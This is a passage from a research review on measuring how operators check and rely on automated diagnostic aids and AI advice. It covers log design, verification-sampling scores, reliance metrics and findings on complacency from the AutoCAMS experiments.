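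The low rate of clicking is easy to understand, because everyone received $3.75 whatever they answered. Spending an extra minute on a question or accepting a wrong answer made no difference to their pay. It is perhaps more surprising that 45 people clicked every time.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave participants much easier access to the evidence. The researchers asked 208 people to assess eight claims with the help of an AI system that gave a verdict, its certainty and, for some participants, an explanation. Participants could open two documents on which the system had based its verdict by clicking once on a box for each in the same window. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed.

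That figure is not directly comparable with the 22% to 28% in the earlier experiment, which is the share of questions on which someone opened at least one source. The share of people who ever opened anything is a closer comparison. It was 39% (119 of 308) in Kim and colleagues' experiment and 99% (205 of 208) in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

Easier access is one likely reason for the gap. Warren and colleagues offer two others: their explanations referred directly to the documents, and participants may have thought fact-checking more serious than answering trivia. Their results count against the first, because the group without explanations opened the documents most. As for the second, they note that people in an earlier study clicked on sources only about 7% of the time, even when the questions concerned health. Ease of access remains the most convincing reason, but a proper test would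 let some people open the evidence with one click and require others to follow an external link to the same evidence.

The task also affected what participants paid attention to. In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction and set a five-minute limit, which shifted attention towards the AI. Similarly, an operator who has to find out what is wrong with the plant may look at more evidence than one who only has to choose "accept" or "reject".

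In the sodium example, opening an explanation can use up most of the time that a check is worth. If a trend plot takes six seconds to load, an operator who should spend at most 8.4 seconds on the check has 2.4 seconds left to read it. With the more reliable program, the operator would do better to stop waiting before the plot appears.

### When an explanation displaces evidence

An operator who reads an explanation may not check the evidence. This is useful if the explanation contains what the operator needed to know, but it can also leave an error undiscovered. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of participants without a natural-language explanation opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the AI's verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of its uncertainty. Warren and colleagues introduce these figures as proportions of documents, but they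 make more sense as proportions of participants, because their average weighted by group size is 65%, almost the same as the 64% of all participants who opened every document.

Kim and colleagues found a much smaller difference in the same direction. When Theta's answer was correct, participants clicked on a source in 25.0% of cases with an explanation and 28.2% without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

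In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) counted how often people opened reference documents under four displays. They gave 12 people language-model answers about a fictional company, some with deliberate errors, and asked three quiz questions about each answer. Participants could open the documents with a button. The first display was plain text, and the second highlighted every suspect sentence in one colour. The third used different colours for sentences that contradicted the documents and sentences that the documents did not support. The fourth added a short explanation of each warning. Everyone used all four displays, with 20 answers for each.

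| Display | Reference views per 20 answers | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No highlighting | 9.33 | 78.1% |
| One colour | 10.83 | 84.4% |
| Two colours | 12.25 | 87.5% |
| Two colours and explanations | 9.08 | 86.9% |

Reference views fell from 12.25 to 9.08 when the display added explanations to the colour highlighting, though the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.06). People opened about as many documents with the full display as with no highlighting, so explanations seem only to have cancelled the extra checking that the colours prompted. Kamei and colleagues tentatively suggest that people accepted the explanation in place of the document, and some participants wrote that explanations saved effort or worked as excerpts of the evidence.

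The simple model gives a reason to expect that reading explanations will displace some checking of the evidence. Suppose the operator reads an explanation that would reveal 70% of errors and finds nothing wrong. The chance that the advice is wrong falls from 2% to about 0.6%. If the underlying evidence would reveal 70% of the remaining errors, opening it is worth 2.6 seconds instead of 8.4. An operator who reads the explanation and skips the evidence could therefore be acting reasonably.

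The explanation may expose fewer errors than it seems to. If it exposes only 10% of them, the chance of a wrong diagnosis is still about 1.8% after the operator has read it, and checking the evidence is worth 7.6 seconds. An operator who believes it exposes the higher share will skip a worthwhile check. Fluent writing could encourage this mistake by making the explanation seem like a thorough test of the diagnosis.

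Neither experiment shows that displacement made decisions clearly worse. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants used the AI's wrong predictions 36% of the time without explanations, 39% with explanations of the verdict and 32% with explanations of uncertainty, and the groups did not differ reliably. Quiz accuracy in Kamei and colleagues' study hardly changed when explanations appeared. But the explanations in both studies included quotes from the documents, so readers who skipped the source had still seen part of the evidence. The results may not apply to plant fault explanations that include no readings.

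Kamei and colleagues also reversed the warning labels on 10 of a further 20 answers, using the two-colour display without explanations. Quiz accuracy was 78.6% on the answers with reversed labels and 90.0% on the others. There was no clear difference in how often people opened the documents, so the misleading warnings do not seem to have made them check more. The two sets contained different questions, and this test always came last, so the drop in accuracy may have had other causes.

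### Trust and the choice between explanation and evidence

After the fact-checking task, Warren and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the AI system. People with higher trust more often said they had used its explanations (r = 0.26) and less often said they had used the evidence (r = −0.29). Both correlations are small. Trust accounted for about 7% of the variation in reported explanation use and 8% in reported evidence use. Since trust was measured after the task, these correlations don't show which came first. People may have used the evidence because they distrusted the system, or they may have come to distrust it because of what they read. One participant gave distrust as the reason for checking, writing that they "didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

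These correlations are based on what participants said they had used. The software logged when they opened a document, but it couldn't do the same for explanations because it showed them automatically. Reported use can differ from logged use. People without explanations were much more likely to open every document, yet all three groups reported using the evidence for a similar share of their decisions, between 65% and 71%. The group without explanations also reported using the "AI explanation" in 34% of their decisions, although the text they saw only restated the verdict and the certainty score.

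If the pattern holds for explanations on request, an operator who opens an explanation may already trust the system and want reassurance, while an operator who opens the sensor readings may be more doubtful. Verification sampling measures how much of the necessary information an operator opened before deciding, so it could give both operators the same score unless the analyst counts explanations and sensor readings separately.

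## Turning a record of checks into a measure of reliance

To measure reliance, an analyst needs a fairly detailed log to determine what each click opened, whether the operator needed that information to test the advice, and whether the operator went on to accept advice that was wrong.

### What the log should contain

One of the clearest examples of such a log comes from AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise the system. When a fault occurred, a master alarm came on and, for 42 of the students, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs were hidden until a student clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds. The aid gave no reasons for its diagnoses, so the clicks were checks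 of the underlying evidence only.

A log for the sodium loop could follow the same pattern. Suppose the program reports that the temperature sensor TC 117 is faulty, and the software records these events:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | Diagnosis appears; screen shows a plant overview without temperature trends; one alarm active |
| 10:02:06–10:02:14 | Operator views the trend from TC 117 |
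| 10:02:15–10:02:21 | Operator views the trend from a neighbouring temperature sensor |
| 10:02:21 | New alarm: low level in a storage tank |
| 10:02:22–10:02:30 | Operator views the tank level |
| 10:02:31–10:02:35 | Operator views pump vibration |
| 10:02:36–10:02:42 | Operator views the trend from the flow sensor FT 103 |
| 10:02:45 | Operator accepts the diagnosis |
| Next day | Technicians test TC 117 and confirm the fault |

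An analyst can use the time when the diagnosis appeared to separate checks from ordinary monitoring. Manzey and colleagues counted only the readings that a student opened between the master alarm and the first repair order. An operator who accepts a diagnosis quickly may have already seen the evidence, so if the log runs continuously, the analyst can look back over the previous few minutes before calling the acceptance careless.

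For a similar reason, the analyst needs to know what was on the screen. If the overview already showed the neighbouring temperature, the operator could have read it without clicking.

The times when an operator opens and closes an explanation distinguish an eight-second look from an accidental click. Only looks before the decision count as checks, and the time of the decision identifies them.

Somebody also has to establish, often much later, whether the diagnosis was right. Technicians can test a temperature sensor, but advice written by a language model is harder to judge. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the output of these models can be partially correct. If an answer names the right sensor but proposes the wrong remedy, the log should record separately whether each part was right.

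The log should include workload because, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A log from quiet shifts could make operators look more careful than they are under pressure. Manzey and colleagues gave the students a workload questionnaire after each 40-minute block. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. The questionnaire gave one rating per block, but a late or missing carbon dioxide entry could show that a student was struggling during a particular fault.

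Alarms explain some clicks that would otherwise look odd. In the sodium log, the operator opened the tank level just after a tank alarm that had nothing to do with TC 117. Alarms also need to be recorded separately because an operator may rely on a system to detect faults but still check its diagnoses. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to faults that the system missed during training. Those participants became less complacent about the alarms but no less complacent about the diagnoses. A log that starts only when a diagnosis appears would not capture complacency about alarms, since a missed fault produces no diagnosis.

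Some checks take place outside the software. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting by 77 people working with a language model, as well as switches to other windows, as a sign that someone was using another tool. But a click log would not record a control-room operator phoning a technician or walking over to a gauge.

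### Scoring the checks

The simplest measure is verification time, the time from when the advice appears to when the operator decides. In the sodium log it is 45 seconds, though the operator spent eight of those seconds on the tank level.

Researchers stop timing at slightly different points. Manzey and colleagues stopped at the first repair order, whether right or wrong. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested 88 students on AutoCAMS and stopped timing when the student confirmed or vetoed the aid's proposal. The choice can affect comparisons between interfaces. In the 2012 experiment, some students had to send the repair order themselves, while the most automated version of the aid sent it after they confirmed the diagnosis. A shorter time with that version could partly reflect fewer manual steps, even if the students checked just as much.

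Two other measures compare what the operator opened with what a proper check would involve. They depend on a task analysis, in which someone works out what information would confirm each possible diagnosis and rule out the alternatives. Relevant items are all those that could help to test the diagnosis. Necessary items are the smaller set that the operator must see to verify it unambiguously. The scores are:

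Sampling of relevant items = relevant items opened ÷ all relevant items

Sampling of necessary items = necessary items opened ÷ all necessary items

Manzey and colleagues abbreviate these as AVIS-R and AVIS-N. "Verification sampling", or AVIS without a suffix, refers to necessary items. The simplest AutoCAMS faults had two necessary readings, and harder ones had three or four. For the most complex faults, two readings still left two possible diagnoses, and the students had to make two control interventions to tell them apart. The researchers counted these interventions as part of a full verification, so a log may need to include test actions as well as what the operator opened.

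Suppose the task analysis for the sodium loop finds four necessary items: the trends from TC 117, the neighbouring temperature sensor, FT 103 and a temperature sensor on the other side of the heat exchanger. Pump speed and heater power are relevant but not necessary. The operator opened three of the four necessary items, so verification sampling is 75%. The operator opened neither of the other two, so sampling of relevant items is three out of six, or 50%.

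The tank level and pump vibration were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but checking them raised the raw count to five, which looks diligent. A colleague who opened only the four necessary items would have a lower count but a verification sampling score of 100%.

Calculating both scores helps because an operator may drop optional checks and keep the essential ones. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, for example, participants sampled relevant readings less over the session but kept sampling necessary readings at a steady level. An analyst with only the relevant score might have mistaken growing efficiency for complacency.

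A verification sampling score of 75% does not mean that the operator had a 75% chance of catching an error. The operator in the sodium log never opened the temperature on the other side of the exchanger. If only that reading could expose a wrong diagnosis, the other three would not help. Averages can also hide differences between operators. An operator who opens three of the four items every time averages 75% without ever completing a verification, and one who opens all four in three-quarters of cases and none in the rest has the same average. Reporting the share of diagnoses that each operator fully verified would distinguish them.

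The scores measure how completely the operator checked, but a complete check may be more than the risk justifies. The scores also do not show that the operator understood what was on the screen.

Opening the program's reasons should not raise either score, because those reasons are not independent evidence. But if they quote a live sensor reading, the log should record that, because the operator may have seen a necessary item without opening its trend.

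Researchers seldom record how people use explanations. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 articles found in a search that ended in February 2024. The articles included 126 measurements of the quality or use of explanations, but only 13 concerned what people did with the explanations. Five counted clicks, four measured time spent, three recorded access to explanations and one recorded how people initiated them. In most of the others, people rated the explanations, for example on how useful or understandable they were.

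One measure in the survey divides the number of explanations a person started by the number of hints they received. This is better than a raw count because someone who receives fifty hints has more chances to ask for an explanation than someone who receives five.

### Scoring the decisions

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should distinguish people's engagement with explanations from its outcomes, because the two often do not align. Researchers therefore need to measure reliance separately, starting with how often the operator accepts correct advice and how often the operator accepts wrong advice.

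Suppose the operator has now received 100 diagnoses, 90 correct and 10 wrong, and has accepted 87 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones.

Acceptance of correct advice = correct recommendations accepted ÷ all correct recommendations = 87 ÷ 90, or 97%

Acceptance of wrong advice = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations = 5 ÷ 10, or 50%

The overall acceptance rate, 92%, is a poor measure of the quality of the decisions. Assume that rejecting a wrong diagnosis always leads to the right decision and rejecting a correct one always leads to a wrong decision. This operator then makes 92 right decisions. Another operator with the same acceptance rate could make 98 by accepting every correct diagnosis and only two wrong ones. A third could make 82 by accepting all ten wrong diagnoses and rejecting eight correct ones.

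*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often conflate reliance with the quality of decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows advice from how well the person distinguishes between situations. It measures the losses from each against what a rational decision-maker would achieve in the same task. In the sodium example, accepting every diagnosis would give 90 right decisions, so the operator's judgement added only two.

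A combined score may also rise without people getting better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20), so the result is compatible with a modest fall or a modest rise.

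Acceptance rates do not show whether the advice changed the operator's mind. To find that out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. This procedure makes three more measures possible:

Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice ÷ decisions that initially differed from the advice

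Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) = initial mistakes corrected by following correct advice ÷ all initial mistakes where the advice was correct

Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) = correct initial decisions kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct initial decisions where the advice was wrong

The names of the last two follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which also gives the formula for the switch fraction. The switch fraction, RAIR and RSR all require a decision recorded before the advice appears.

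Suppose the operator had written down a diagnosis before seeing each of the program's 100 diagnoses. When the program was right, the operator's own diagnosis was wrong 20 times, and the operator switched 17 times, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 85%. When the program was wrong, the operator had the right diagnosis seven times and kept it five times, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 71%. In the other three cases where the program was wrong, the operator had made the same mistake. Across the 27 disagreements, the operator switched 19 times, a switch fraction of 70%.

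Reporting both relative measures is useful because one can change without the other. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations increased RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR fell from 72% to 69%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 100% on both measures in practice, partly because some errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise.

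Unlike most of the literature, they also define reliance as appropriate when a person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The sodium operator would pass this test despite accepting half of the wrong diagnoses, with 92 right decisions with advice, compared with 77 alone and 90 for the program.

RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the first decision matches the advice, because an analyst can't tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgement. This is reasonable, but it changes the apparent rate of over-reliance. The operator accepted 50% of all wrong diagnoses, but abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in only two of seven cases, or 29%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives a formula for over-reliance that divides those two cases by all 27 disagreements, for a rate of 7%. Because the same log can produce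 three such different rates, a published figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers say what they divided by.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found no settled convention for measuring reliance. Ten experiments measured it mainly from the final decision and whether the advice was correct, and ten used the relative measures. The other two measured whether the technology's influence improved or worsened the decision. Thirteen experiments measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the measures have had little testing on experts in the task.

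In most of the experiments, participants had to make a decision before seeing the advice, but this would be difficult in a control room. The operator would first have to diagnose each fault unaided, which could use up the time the program was meant to save and might change how the operator treats its advice.

Manzey and colleagues instead showed the aid's diagnosis with the alarm, and compared students who had the aid with a separate group who didn't. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for one planned fault, and 13 of the 14 students without the aid found the right cause of that fault. Most of the students with the aid would therefore probably have found it by themselves, although the experiment can't show which ones.

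Trust ratings cannot replace these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their trust in an AI system and their willingness to rely on it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

### Joining checks to decisions

The next step is to find out whether the operator accepts fewer wrong diagnoses after checking. The table below divides the same 100 diagnoses by whether the operator opened at least one necessary item before deciding.

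| | Evidence opened | Evidence not opened | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong advice accepted | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Correct advice accepted | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 87 of 90 (97%) |

Opening the evidence appears to have reduced over-reliance from 100% to 17%. It also seems to have led to some rejections of correct advice, since all three came after the operator had opened something. A separate table for explanations would show whether reading the program's reasons had a similar pattern.

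Filling in the table requires knowing whether each of the 100 diagnoses was right. If technicians investigated only the diagnoses the operator rejected, they would find five wrong ones but miss the five wrong ones the operator accepted, and over-reliance would appear to be zero. If testing every accepted diagnosis is too expensive, testing a random sample would give an estimate of how many were wrong.

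Even with complete records, the 17% depends on a single accepted diagnosis. If the operator had accepted one more, the rate would have been 33%; with none, it would have been zero. The exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with the result, is 0.4% to 64%. For the four wrong diagnoses that the operator did not check, the interval is 40% to 100%.

To estimate a rate near 17% to within about 10 percentage points, an analyst would need around 54 wrong diagnoses for which the operator had opened the evidence. If the program is wrong 2% of the time and the operator checks 60% of its errors, collecting that many would take about 4,500 diagnoses.

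The difference between the columns may still be real. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives p = 0.048. But this does not show that opening the evidence caused the difference, because the operator chose which diagnoses to check.

Suppose six of the ten wrong diagnoses conflicted with something the operator had already noticed, such as a temperature on another screen. The operator opened the evidence for those six to confirm the suspicion and rejected five, as they would have without it. The other four looked plausible, so the operator accepted them without checking. The first row of the table would be the same, even though opening the evidence changed none of the operator's decisions about wrong advice.

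The table contains a hint of this. The program was wrong in 6 of the 36 cases the operator checked, or 17%, and in 4 of the other 64, or 6%. An operator who checked when something looked odd would produce this pattern, but with so few errors it could also be due to chance.

Selection can also make a useful check appear harmful. If an operator opens the evidence only for the most confusing diagnoses, decisions made after checking may be worse than the easy decisions made without it. Workload can also distort the comparison, because an operator may check more when the plant is quiet and make better decisions then for other reasons.

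### Planted errors, random access and statistical models

Researchers can make up for a shortage of wrong advice by planting errors, which also lets them know which advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right 86% of the time, but chose each participant's 16 reviews so that it was wrong about eight of them. Acceptance rates are calculated separately for correct and wrong advice, so the extra errors do not automatically distort either rate.

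An operator who keeps finding mistakes is likely to become more suspicious than one working with a reliable program. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants no feedback during the main task, which probably reduced this effect, but operators in a real plant often learn when a diagnosis was wrong.

To keep the error a surprise, Manzey and colleagues had the aid diagnose 18 faults correctly before it gave a wrong diagnosis. Each student faced only one such error, so the researchers could estimate a rate of over-reliance for a group but not for an individual. Giving each student more wrong diagnoses would have changed the behavior they were trying to measure, since Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had experienced an early failure checked more afterwards.

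When the output is a piece of writing, researchers can measure how much of a planted error remains in it. Liu and colleagues put plausible misinformation into a language model's answers and assessed how far it influenced each participant's finished work. This method suits partly correct advice better than a record of "accept" or "reject". For diagnoses of plant faults, researchers should introduce the errors in a simulator, where following a wrong diagnosis does no damage.

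Planting errors does not solve the selection problem, because operators still choose which diagnoses to check. Randomising how easy the evidence is to reach can help. A training simulator could put the sensor trends one click away for a random half of the diagnoses and behind several menus for the other half. The analyst would then compare all the diagnoses in one half with all those in the other, whether or not the operator opened the trends.

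Suppose operators receive 800 planted errors, 400 with easy access to the evidence and 400 with slow access. With easy access, they open the evidence for 240 errors and accept 200 of the 400. With slow access, they open it for 80 and accept 240 of the 400. Easy access therefore reduces acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 50%.

For every 100 errors, easy access led to 40 more checks and 10 fewer wrong acceptances. This suggests that about one in four of the extra checks prevented a wrong acceptance. The calculation assumes that access affected decisions only by changing whether operators opened the evidence. It would be misleading if, for example, searching through menus distracted them from the rest of the plant. Even with 800 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point reduction is about 3 to 17 points.

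Researchers more often randomise whether people receive an explanation, as Schemmer and colleagues did. This design measures the effect of providing an explanation but not of choosing to open one.

Statistical models can help when a log covers several operators. Suppose operators A and B each receive 50 wrong diagnoses. A accepts 20% of them and B accepts 80%, whether or not they check a diagnosis by opening the evidence. A checks 40 of the diagnoses and B checks 10. If an analyst combines their records, the acceptance rate is 32% with checking and 68% without. Checking appears to cut over-reliance by about half, although it made no difference to either operator.

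A mixed-effects logistic regression can separate differences between operators from differences between cases. In a simple version, the model is:

log-odds of accepting wrong advice = baseline + effect of opening evidence + operator's tendency + difficulty of the case

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of accepting to the chance of rejecting. The operator term allows for A being more sceptical than B, and the case term for some errors being harder to spot. To estimate the model, the analyst needs an identifying code for each operator and case, and several operators have to face the same cases. A simulator can present the same fault to every operator, but a working plant rarely does.

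The model still cannot adjust for an operator's suspicion about a particular diagnosis unless the log records it. The software could have operators rate their confidence in the diagnosis before they open anything, but this would interrupt them and might itself prompt a check.

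## What recorded checks show about complacency

Experiments with AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft life-support system, combined planted errors with a detailed log of checks, so they show both what students checked and whether checking protected them from wrong advice. The results concern checks of underlying evidence and may not hold for checks of explanations.

### The task and the aid

AutoCAMS regulates oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until something fails. Manzey and colleagues used a version with nine possible faults, including leaking valves, blocked valves and defective sensors. When the alarm came on, the student had to find the cause and send the matching repair order. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student controlled the affected system by hand. If the order was wrong, the alarm stayed on and the manual work continued until the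 student sent the right one.

In their experiment with 56 students, 14 had no aid, and three groups of 14 each had a different version of it. All three versions gave the same diagnosis. The simplest did nothing more, the middle version also listed the actions to take, and the most automated version carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The students had trained for several hours and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told those with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

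The aid helped students when it was right. Students who had it sent the correct repair order on the first try for nearly every fault, compared with about 91% of faults for students working alone. Those with the most automated version identified faults in 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two versions, and their workload ratings fell the most.

The most automated version also had a drawback. In the last 40 minutes, the researchers removed the aid and everyone had to manage faults alone again. Students who had used the simpler versions kept oxygen within its limits better than they had at the start, while those who had used the most automated version did slightly worse. They could still diagnose faults, but they had missed an hour or two of practice at controlling the system by hand.

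### How thoroughly people checked

While the aid's diagnoses were correct, students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average. It is hard to call this complacency, especially since they also had other tasks.

Students checked harder faults less completely, making 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, 93.1% for harder ones and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required test actions on the system.

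The shortfall on the most complex faults came mainly from students with the most automated aid, most of whom opened the readings but skipped the test actions. Manzey and colleagues note that these students never had to control the system themselves after confirming a diagnosis, and suggest that they carried this habit over into checking. Effort may also have mattered, because the most automated aid let students finish with a single confirmation, while those with simpler aids had manual work to do anyway.

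Bahner and colleagues recorded much less checking. The 23 engineering students in their analysis opened about 60% of the relevant readings before acting on a diagnosis. Part of the difference may be because the researchers scored relevant readings instead of necessary ones. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, and about 80% of those who did had not completed the check.

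During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who later accepted it opened 49%. A supervisor with access to the log could have identified many of the students at risk before the aid made a wrong diagnosis.

The same approach would have worked poorly in the 56-student experiment, where students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened a similar share of the necessary readings to those who caught it. Sampling scores differ little from person to person when nearly everyone checks nearly everything.

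### Errors after a complete check

In the 56-person experiment, 42 students had an aid, and 18 of them (43%) accepted its one wrong diagnosis. Those 18 were six of the 14 students with the simplest version, seven of the 14 with the middle one and five of the 14 with the most automated. Groups of 14 are too small to tell whether the version made any difference. The combined figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 59%, and it depends on a single fault that may have been unusually easy or hard to catch.

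The wrong advice clearly did harm, as 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed that fault correctly. Correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses by about nine percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by about 36 points, assuming that everyone who rejected the wrong advice found the true cause. On those figures, the aid would improve diagnosis overall as long as it was wrong less than about 20% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because students would probably be more suspicious of an aid that failed so often.

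The most surprising result is that 11 of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong, so their verification sampling on that fault was perfect. The other seven had left out at least one necessary reading.

At least 31% of the students who made a complete check still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Eleven students did this, and only 24 caught the error, so even if all 24 had checked everything, no more than 35 students made a complete check.

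The time students spent on each reading was more informative than the number of readings they opened. Students who caught the aid's error spent longer per reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. An analyst could look for the same pattern in a plant log by comparing an operator's time per reading with that operator's average.

Forcing operators to look for longer might not help. The students who caught the error may have slowed down because they had already noticed that something was wrong. If so, a compulsory delay would only make inattentive operators wait.

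Manzey and colleagues suspected a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which the 11 students looked at the readings without taking them in. The researchers doubted that the students had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway, because students who did so would probably have slowed down too. Misunderstanding also seemed unlikely, since the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

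They tested this idea in another experiment with 88 new students, who all used the most automated aid. Reichenbach and colleagues had already reported the same experiment in 2010, so the two papers provide one set of evidence. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong. The student then had to say what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the important ones related to each other.

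Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and their logs and answers pointed to three routes to the error:

| What the student did | Students |
|---|---:|
| Left out at least one necessary reading | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Opened every necessary reading, reported the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students who could not report the readings correctly said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. They would have seen a standard flow if the aid's diagnosis had been right, so they seem to have remembered the value they expected. The student who knew about the contradiction could not give a clear reason for ignoring it.

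The questionnaire cannot fully separate failing to notice a reading from forgetting it, because students answered only after making their decision. Of the 77 who caught the error, four could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened, but those who caught the error had good reason to remember a value that had changed their minds. The evidence for looking without seeing also comes from only four people, though it is stronger when combined with the 11 students in the earlier experiment who opened everything and never slowed down.

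### Experience of failure

The 88-student experiment also tested how previous experience with the aid affected checking. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the very beginning of the session, and the other half saw no failure until the end. Within each half, some students had five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others had 20. The table shows how many accepted it:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | All |
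|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure appears to have cut later errors by about three-quarters, but this is uncertain because only 11 students made the error. Manzey and colleagues report a significant difference from a chi-squared test, but Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable with such small counts, gives a borderline p-value of 0.049.

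The checking records support the result. In the longer session, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for the others. The first group was still checking more closely at the end of the session, two hours after the failure.

The students' trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed close to complete throughout. A supervisor relying on trust questionnaires would have concluded that the failure no longer affected the students, when it still affected how much they checked.

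Experiencing one kind of failure does not seem to prepare people for another. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid missed two of the ten training faults for about half of the students. The researchers told the others that failures could happen but never showed them one. In the main session, the students who had experienced the misses opened 19.1 readings a minute while no alarm was on, compared with 14.4 for the others.

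The benefit was largest the first time the aid missed a fault in the main session. Only 18% of the students who had experienced misses in training failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 80% of those who had only received a warning. By the next missed fault, the figures were 18% and 22%. The warned students had apparently learned more from the first miss than from the warning. Each percentage is based on only about ten people, but chance does not easily explain the initial gap.

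Bahner and colleagues found no matching improvement in how students checked diagnoses, and they also describe the reverse case from earlier work in the same laboratory. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor more while the alarm was silent. The students apparently judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, each on its own record. That is a sensible way to judge a machine, so a training simulator has to include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

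### Attention and learned carelessness

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency and automation bias mainly to attention. A function that the automation handles well is an obvious place for a busy operator to save attention. The operator may then leave some readings unopened, which would be visible in the log. But the operator may also keep opening the usual readings out of habit while thinking about something else, in which case the log would look the same as before.

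This account explains 10 of the 11 errors in the 88-student experiment, all except the one by the student who knew about the contradiction. It also explains why people made mistakes despite plenty of training and a clear warning. They knew how to check and mostly carried out the steps, but the steps only help if people pay attention while doing them. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which makes sense if practice lets people check with less thought.

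Reichenbach and colleagues describe two feedback loops through which experience could shift an operator's attention over time. In the positive loop, the aid gives good advice, so the operator trusts it more and puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is usually right, nothing goes wrong, which encourages the operator to check even less. Other researchers have called this "learned carelessness". In the negative loop, a failure lowers the operator's trust and prompts more checking.

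These experiments give good support for the negative loop but much less for the positive loop. Students trusted the aid more as it went on giving correct diagnoses, but the only clear decline in their checking was in optional readings. The share of necessary readings they opened did not fall reliably in either the 56-student or the 88-student experiment. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors either. Of the students who had seen 20 in a row before the final failure, 11% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 14% of those who had seen five.

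Learned carelessness may take longer to develop. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects build up over months and years in real work, while their sessions lasted a few hours. The students had also just been warned that the aid could fail. An operator who was last warned three years ago and has since seen two thousand correct diagnoses might behave very differently.

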